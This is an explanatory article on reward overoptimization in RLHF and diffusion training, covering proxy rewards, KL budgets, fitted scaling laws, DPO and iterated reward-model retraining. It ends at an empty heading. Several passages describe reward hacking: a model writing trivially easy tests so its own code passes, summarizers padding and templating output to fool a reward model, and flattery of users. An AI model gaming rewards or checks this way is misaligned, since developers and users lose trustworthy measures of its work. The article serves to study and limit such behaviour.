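# Limiting optimization depth and horizon as a guard against reward overoptimization

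## What is reward overoptimization, and which limits on optimization might prevent it?

Reward overoptimization occurs when further training raises a system's reward but lowers the quality that the reward is meant to measure. It arises because developers can seldom specify exactly what they want from a system such as a chatbot or an image generator, so they use a measurable substitute, such as a score from a model trained on human judgments or a set of automatic tests. The substitute usually matches what they want within the range of behaviour it was built for, but often fails to match it outside that range. Early training mostly finds behaviour that is better by both standards, while later training increasingly finds behaviour that earns more reward without being what the developers want. Some remedies keep the same substitute but limit the optimization, for instance by stopping training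 early, truncating gradients or reducing how far ahead the system plans.

Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem when training language models to summarize Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries, recorded which one they preferred, and trained a model to predict the choice. They then trained language models to write summaries that scored well with this predictor, using varying amounts of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred them less often than predicted, and with the strongest, human preference fell as the predictor's score rose. Where a human had written that a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics, a heavily optimized model wrote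 a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow nearly the same template, including the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea for help.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The predictor's score in this case is a proxy reward, the quantity that training maximizes. The true reward is what the developers wanted the score to track, which is how good the summaries are. Each measurement of the true reward takes human time, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large reward model. They treated its scores as correct by definition and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. The large model's score, called the gold reward, can be computed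 for every output at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they intend.

As optimization proceeds, proxy reward climbs, and true reward climbs with it for a while, peaks and then descends. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the sign of trouble as a pair of inequalities. If $\hat J(\pi_t)$ is the average proxy reward after $t$ steps of optimization and $J(\pi_t)$ the average true reward, overoptimization is under way when

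$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t).$$

An inaccurate proxy does not always produce this pattern. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but harmless, because it still ranks the outputs correctly. Random noise does not produce the pattern either, at least in the simplest case, where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise, but true reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs outside the range on which the reward model was trained. A bias that is mild inside that range can become the main thing that training optimizes. Stiennon and colleagues measured one such bias. When a labeler's edit improved a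 summary by making it shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, so training on that score could reward padding.

Researchers use the terms in this field loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among several closely related names, and traces the phenomenon to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. It can occur from the start of training and can leave true reward unchanged. Overoptimization, by contrast, refers to the part of the curve where true reward falls, whatever behaviour causes it.

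### How optimization changes a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment, so the whole model is the policy. A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Developers fit it to pairs of responses so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other.

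Reinforcement learning then improves the policy by trial and error. In a policy-gradient update, the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance along the average of

$$(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score and $b$ a baseline such as the mean score of the batch. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, training repeats this procedure while trying to preserve the general abilities of the initial model.

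The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right].$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is zero when the two agree exactly, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the starting policy gives a certain response to a prompt 1% of the time and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence for that prompt is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Many training set-ups subtract a KL penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty partly to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also varied $\beta$, rather than the number of training steps, to make the lightly and heavily optimized summarizers described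 above.

Best-of-$n$ sampling optimizes without changing any parameters. The policy writes $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that this procedure is effectively a policy itself, and that a small $n$ keeps it close to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues compute its divergence from the starting policy as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which Wahi treats only as an upper bound. By this formula, choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

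Diffusion models, which generate images, allow a more direct kind of optimization. Such a model starts from random noise and applies a network over and over, often several dozen times, removing a little noise at each step until a picture remains. If the reward is itself a differentiable function of the picture, for example the output of a network that predicts aesthetic ratings, training can use the slope of the reward instead of comparing samples. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, applies the chain rule backwards from the reward through the last denoising step, then the one before it, and so on to the initial noise. Write each of $N$ steps as $x_s=f_\theta(x_{s-1})$, with $x_N$ the finished picture. The full gradient is a sum with one term per step:

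$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_N}\,\frac{\partial x_N}{\partial x_s}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_{s-1})}{\partial\theta}.$$

The last factor holds $x_{s-1}$ fixed, so each term captures how the parameters affect the picture through step $s$ alone. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the last $K$ terms, where $K$ is the truncation depth.

### Four limits and what they restrict

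A cap on the number of updates limits how far training can move the policy. If each update moves the parameters by at most some fixed amount, a hundred updates can move them by at most a hundred times that amount. But the change in behaviour, measured by KL divergence, may not grow in proportion to the number of updates. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple the divergence. A KL penalty and a small $n$ in best-of-n sampling also keep the policy near its start.

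Truncation depth restricts the direction of each update but not how far the model can move over many updates. Ten thousand truncated updates can move a model as far as ten thousand full ones, though probably to a different place. In a diffusion model, the early steps largely determine a picture's composition and the late steps its fine detail, so a gradient through the last few steps mostly reflects detail. But the steps usually share the same parameters, so a truncated update also changes what happens in the early steps, without accounting for how those changes affect the reward.

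Shortening simulated rollouts is one way to limit systems that plan. A planner with a learned model of its environment simulates several sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward along each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Shorter rollouts give the planner fewer futures to choose from and give simulation errors less time to accumulate. The simulator is a second proxy, alongside the reward, so a search over many long simulated futures tends to find those in which the simulator's errors raise the predicted reward.

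The horizon over which reward is credited determines which consequences of an action count in training. It is usually set by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward that arrives $j$ steps after an action by $\gamma^j$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and with $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts. The credit horizon is easy to confuse with rollout length because both count steps into the future, but the two can differ. A planner that simulates five steps and then adds an estimate of all later reward has a short rollout and a long horizon.

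Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a case in which the credit horizon determines whether training rewards a hack. A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward from the second, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With a horizon of one step, training no longer rewards easy tests for the success they bring later, however many updates it runs. Shortening the horizon does not remove the reward for padding a summary, because the policy receives that reward as soon as it submits the summary. Stopping training early can at least limit how much padding the policy learns. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent hacks that are rewarded within a single step, such as telling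 users what they want to hear.

Limits on distance from the starting policy can also fail to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues observe that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small, and Wahi adds that an exploit may already lie close to the starting policy. For example, if a response that the starting policy gives one time in a hundred fools the reward model, a policy can switch to it entirely at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, less than that of choosing the best of 1,000 samples.

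### Three tests of a principled limit

Any limit on optimization prevents overoptimization if it is tight enough, since an untrained model cannot overoptimize. A principled limit must therefore do more than prevent overoptimization, and three tests distinguish it from a setting that happened to work.

**The guarantee test.** Does a theorem tie the setting of the limit to the loss of true reward? It should say that at a given setting, and under stated assumptions, the loss stays below a known amount. Some results come close to this without delivering it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a horizon of one step removes an agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the theorem puts no figure on the true reward lost. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, do supply figures, for a stylized model in which the true rewards of possible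 responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy may move at most $\kappa$ nats on average and has $M$ pairwise comparisons to learn from, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. Its average gain $\Delta$ in true reward then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $\kappa$ passes the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling, which is a good reason to stop near there. But the formula bounds only the gain from optimization, not the loss from going too far. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly attainable using a construction in which the proxy is the best estimate of true reward that the comparisons allow. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, so the descending part of the curve does not appear in this construction.

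A limit passes the access test if a developer can choose its setting without measuring true reward. The rule of Aouad and colleagues requires $M$, which is known, and $p$, a stylized quantity that developers cannot read directly from a dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 nats if $p$ is 1 and 8.7 if $p$ is 0.01. In their experiments, they located each peak using the gold reward. In practice, developers can choose limits even less precisely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a 1,700-step training stage that used rewards based on human-style preferences only in the last 400 steps, because they had found that more steps with those rewards may lead to reward hacking. Their evidence includes a run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The precaution is sensible, but it relies on an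 outside measure of quality to reveal the problem.

The frontier test is whether a limit gives more true reward than merely training less, at the same distance from the starting policy. Distance must be held fixed because anything that slows training will look protective after an equal number of steps. The test therefore compares methods by their reward-KL frontier, the highest true reward each reaches at each KL divergence. The KL penalty failed this test in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so its effect resembled early stopping, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

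Even here, KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, and a policy can also change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A method might therefore do well on the frontier test because it uses less KL divergence, without being any less prone to exploiting errors in the proxy. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a useful second check, and on that plot reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike.

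## How does true reward change as a language model is optimized further?

Researchers had often seen true reward rise and then fall during training before Gao and colleagues measured the pattern carefully. Most later studies either apply their formulas to new training methods or look for settings where the formulas fail. Anyone who fixes an optimization budget in advance is guessing where the peak will be, so it matters what determines the peak's position and how much true reward a wrong guess loses.

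### Measuring the curve

Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. To train the proxies, they generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10% for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ as high as 60,000, or by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They set the KL penalty to zero in the main PPO runs because they had found that a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the scores had a standard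 deviation of one.

The resulting curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, which also earned a high gold score. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which beat the sponge on both scores.

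### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues express gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, which makes $d$ proportional to the change itself. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives this quadratic growth by expanding the divergence around the current policy, where the first-order term vanishes. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported that proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$. Its explanation is that the starting policy has not yet been optimized for the reward, so small changes in the right direction raise the reward at a steady rate.

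Gold reward follows a straight line only at first. The two formulas that fit it best were

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),$$

for reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ respectively. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast reward rises to begin with, and the subscripted $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty, sets how fast the returns erode.

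The peak lies where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d$, which gives

$$\log d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}-1,$$

and the gold reward at that point is $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}d^*$. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}d$, so $d^*=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$.

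Suppose a reinforcement learning run has $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.4$. True reward then peaks at $\log d^*=1.5$, so $d^*$ is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. At this peak, the policy scores 1.8 standard deviations above its start. If $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 0.35 instead, the peak moves to 41 nats. Changing $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ by one eighth thus changes the KL divergence at the peak by a factor of about two, because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$.

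The curve is fairly flat near its top. Dividing each formula by its peak value removes the coefficients. With $u=d/d^*$, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is $u(1-\log u)$ for reinforcement learning and $u(2-u)$ for best-of-$n$.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
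| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

In reinforcement learning, a KL budget that is too high or too low by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the possible gain in true reward. With larger errors, overshooting loses more than undershooting, and at about 7.4 times the best KL divergence, the policy's true reward is back to its starting value.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, but the finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally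 sees.

The shape has held up with other models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the curves using openly available models from the Pythia family and a gold reward model built from human preferences. Because a very large $n$ was impractical, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to make the decline clear in their best-of-$n$ experiments. With cleaner labels and an ordinary $n$, best-of-$n$ may never reach the point where true reward peaks.

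### Why a step count does not carry over

In the PPO runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run with twice the ideal number of steps therefore reaches about four times the ideal KL divergence and, by the table above, keeps about 61% of the gain. A run with half the ideal number keeps about 85%.

How far the model moves per step depends on the learning rate and on how closely successive steps align. *Two Clocks* (2026) analyzes an algorithm that takes several steps on the same batch of responses. To first order, each step adds its own contribution to the log ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. The spread of that log ratio is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps if the steps all point the same way, or times the square root of that number if their directions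 are uncorrelated. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the square of this spread, so it grows quadratically with the number of steps when they are aligned and linearly when they are uncorrelated. The roughly quadratic growth in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggests that their updates kept pointing in much the same direction.

A rule such as "stop after 500 steps" is meaningful only for a given learning rate and optimizer. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance. PPO also restrains each update, which slows the drift away from the starting policy by an amount that depends on its settings. Model size matters too. In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps. Developers can easily record KL divergence during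 training, so it is a better unit than steps for limiting optimization, at least within one training method.

### What moves the peak

A policy can be optimized further against a larger reward model before true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ constant across proxy sizes and vary only $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, which fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ makes true reward peak later and higher, so a developer who moves to a larger reward model but keeps the old optimization budget gives up some of the benefit.

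More preference data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought little gold reward. Above that, they all improved with more data. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially.

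Policy size had a weaker effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, and they caution that they tried only two sizes.

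*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives some reason to revisit that result. The paper reports on policies trained to write stories using judges, which are language models that read two stories and state which is better. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold reward. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while the two smallest policies were still close to their best when the recorded window ended at about step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But these peaks are measured in steps, so the larger policy may just have moved away from its starting point faster, and the KL records from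 these runs are too heavily processed to show which explanation is right.

Raychev and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues that larger reward models train better policies. They found this among judges that gave only a verdict, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters and the policy only 4 billion. A judge's accuracy, however, did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on test data are equally robust to optimization.

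The gold judge may explain part of this disagreement, because it was itself a verdict-only model. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each kind and preferred the verdict-only story in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated verdict-only policy opened with the same line. A human reader would probably object to that repetition, so a rising gold rating can hide some overoptimization.

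### Equal KL divergence is not equal optimization

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ because each update builds on the previous one, so the changes accumulate. Best-of-$n$ only selects among responses that the starting policy already gives, and its divergence grows slowly, roughly as $\log n$.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) helps explain why best-of-$n$ needs so little KL divergence to raise proxy reward. It proves that, for long outputs and under simplifying assumptions, best-of-$n$ comes close to the policy with the highest expected proxy reward for a given KL divergence. PPO does not have this property. However, best-of-$n$'s efficiency at raising proxy reward does not make it safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning showed a larger gap between the two rewards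 at first but reached a higher peak gold reward.

The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-$n$, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, can be far too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example that amounts to a starting policy with two equally likely responses. However many samples the system draws, it can at most return the better response every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The error should be small for long, varied responses, which rarely repeat, but it could matter for tasks with short answers.

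### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turning this around gives each policy an implicit reward of

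$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards match the preferences in the data. It was natural to hope that overoptimization would disappear along with the separate proxy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used the same kind of Reddit summaries as Stiennon and colleagues, and set seven values of $\beta$ to allow different amounts of KL divergence. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Runs with loose KL limits peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline began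 before the model had seen any example twice.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. So the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm, and calculations that rely on the exact shape, including the table above, deserve some caution far from the peak.

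The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with IPO. In direct alignment, the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Read this way, the result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models help, although it at first appears to contradict the earlier results.

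Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that leaves much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of those two responses have changed relative to each other. If they start out equal, a policy can minimize the loss by keeping them equal, even if it gives almost all the probability to the third response. The data contain no information about whether that response is good. In a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

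### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the curve turns because outputs drift outside the proxy's training range, an obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the current outputs, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $m$ equal rounds, that distances add up across rounds and that a fresh proxy restores the same coefficients each time. Each round then contributes $(d/m)\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log(d/m))$, and the total is

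$$d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log m).$$

The extra term, $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log m$, multiplies both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak by $m$. In the example with a peak at 4.5, four rounds would raise the best gold reward from 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

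In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and turned negative, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, however, and some overoptimization remained under every variant they tried. They did not see the $m$-fold gain, but they ran every round for a fixed number of steps, whereas the calculation divides one distance among the rounds.

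The best results came from combining the preference data of all rounds and restarting each round from the original policy. Policies that carried on from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimized. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero, even with a newer proxy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety, because a policy that nearly always gives the same kind of response has few alternatives to learn from. Going past the peak in gold reward can therefore do lasting damage, which strengthens the case for a cautious optimization budget whenever later training will build on the result.

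The experiment also shows that KL values transfer poorly between setups. With a combined dataset, these policies did well between 50 and 200 nats, a range that best-of-$n$ could not approach with any feasible $n$. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the best gold rating in one sweep over KL penalties came at a recorded divergence of only 0.9. They had smoothed that value and warn against treating it as a safe threshold.

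### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple formula for its effect. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved in September 2026 provides one. The achievable gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where, as before, $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt and $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward. This limit grows with the square root of either the KL budget $\kappa$ or the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, whichever is smaller.

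The theorem assumes that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from one normal distribution. It also assumes that whoever selects the pairs for comparison knows neither the rewards nor which responses a future prompt will make relevant, and that the starting policy chooses responses without regard to reward. Independence is the most artificial of these assumptions, since real responses resemble one another and a reward model can learn something about many of them from a comparison between two.

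The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, a standard inequality relates an average under one distribution to the KL divergence from another. Because rewards under the starting policy are normal, it gives a bound on the gain $\Delta$ for every positive number $t$:

$$\Delta\le\frac{\kappa}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\kappa}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$. This minimum is linear in $d$, which fits the early part of the measured curves.

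The data limit the achievable reward because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the mean. At best, a policy finds the highest-reward response among the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average. The largest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on average. Neither half of the argument depends on how the developer fits the proxy, so a better training method cannot exceed the ceiling.

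Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows at the same rate as $\log(1+2pM)$, where the two limits meet. A hundredfold increase in comparisons therefore adds about $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the budget. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from $4.2\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The unknown $p$ shifts the budget by nearly the same amount at every dataset size, so a developer who has found a good budget for one dataset could use the formula to adjust it for a larger one without knowing $p$.

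Even the figure of 4.6 nats comes from the upper bound. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. The data limit for this construction is $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which grows half as fast as the limit in the upper bound, so a hundredfold increase in $M$ guarantees only 2.3 additional nats.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$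 and 57% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The law fit well even though gold rewards were visibly skewed, rather than normal as assumed, within the four prompts they examined.

There is strong evidence that returns to preference data are roughly logarithmic, but it applies less directly to choosing a budget. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without human labels or policy training. The fitted lines also describe the height of the peak, while the advice about budgets concerns the amount of optimization at which the peak occurs. With 8,192 responses, best-of-$n$ reaches about 8 nats, short of the 13.3 nats that the formula would allow for the largest dataset if $p$ were 1.

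## When is early stopping equivalent to a ridge penalty?

Stopping training early keeps a model close to its starting parameters, and so does a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared distance from them. In linear models, their effects are so similar that researchers often describe early stopping as an implicit ridge penalty. If the two were exactly equivalent, a developer could use the well-developed theory of ridge penalties to work out what a cap on training protects against. But statisticians built that theory for a different problem, overfitting, in which a model learns the random noise in a finite dataset.

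### The derivation for least squares

Suppose a linear model has to predict one number for each of $n$ examples. The rows of a matrix $X$ hold the features of the examples, the vector $y$ holds the numbers, and the parameters $\theta$ start at zero. Training minimizes the loss

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\|y-X\theta\|^2.$$

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its time $t$ corresponds to the number of gradient descent steps multiplied by the step size.

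The matrix $X^\top X/n$ has perpendicular eigenvectors, and training proceeds independently along each of these directions. The eigenvalue $s$ of a direction measures how much the features vary along it. A direction is strong if $s$ is large and weak if $s$ is small. Let $\hat\theta$ be the coordinate of the least-squares solution along one direction. Gradient flow then obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=s\,(\hat\theta-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta(t)=\left(1-e^{-ts}\right)\hat\theta.$$

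Ridge regression instead adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and trains to convergence. Along the same direction, the slope of the penalized loss is zero when $s(\theta-\hat\theta)+\lambda\theta=0$, which gives

$$\theta=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat\theta.$$

Early stopping and a ridge penalty both recover only a fraction of the least-squares solution, and the fraction is smaller in directions where the data vary less. Setting $\lambda=1/t$ makes the two methods' fractions roughly match. For $t=1$, the fractions are as follows.

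| Eigenvalue $s$ | Early stopping | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00990 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

This is a close match, not an identity. The two fractions differ by up to 0.20, near $ts=2.5$, and no other conversion between $\lambda$ and $t$ makes them equal in every direction. To reproduce early stopping exactly, a ridge penalty has to vary with the direction:

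$$\lambda(s)=\frac{s}{e^{ts}-1}.$$

The equivalent ridge penalty is about $1/t$ in weak directions. At $t=1$, it drops to 0.58 for $s=1$ and to 0.0005 for $s=10$, so early stopping behaves like a ridge penalty that barely shrinks strong directions.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the exact version to ordinary gradient descent with any schedule of step sizes $\eta_1,\eta_2,\dots$ that all parameters share. The unlearned fraction $e^{-ts}$ becomes the product of the factors $1-\eta_i s$. If a step is large enough to overshoot, this product can be negative, which makes the matching penalty negative too.

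### How much the difference costs

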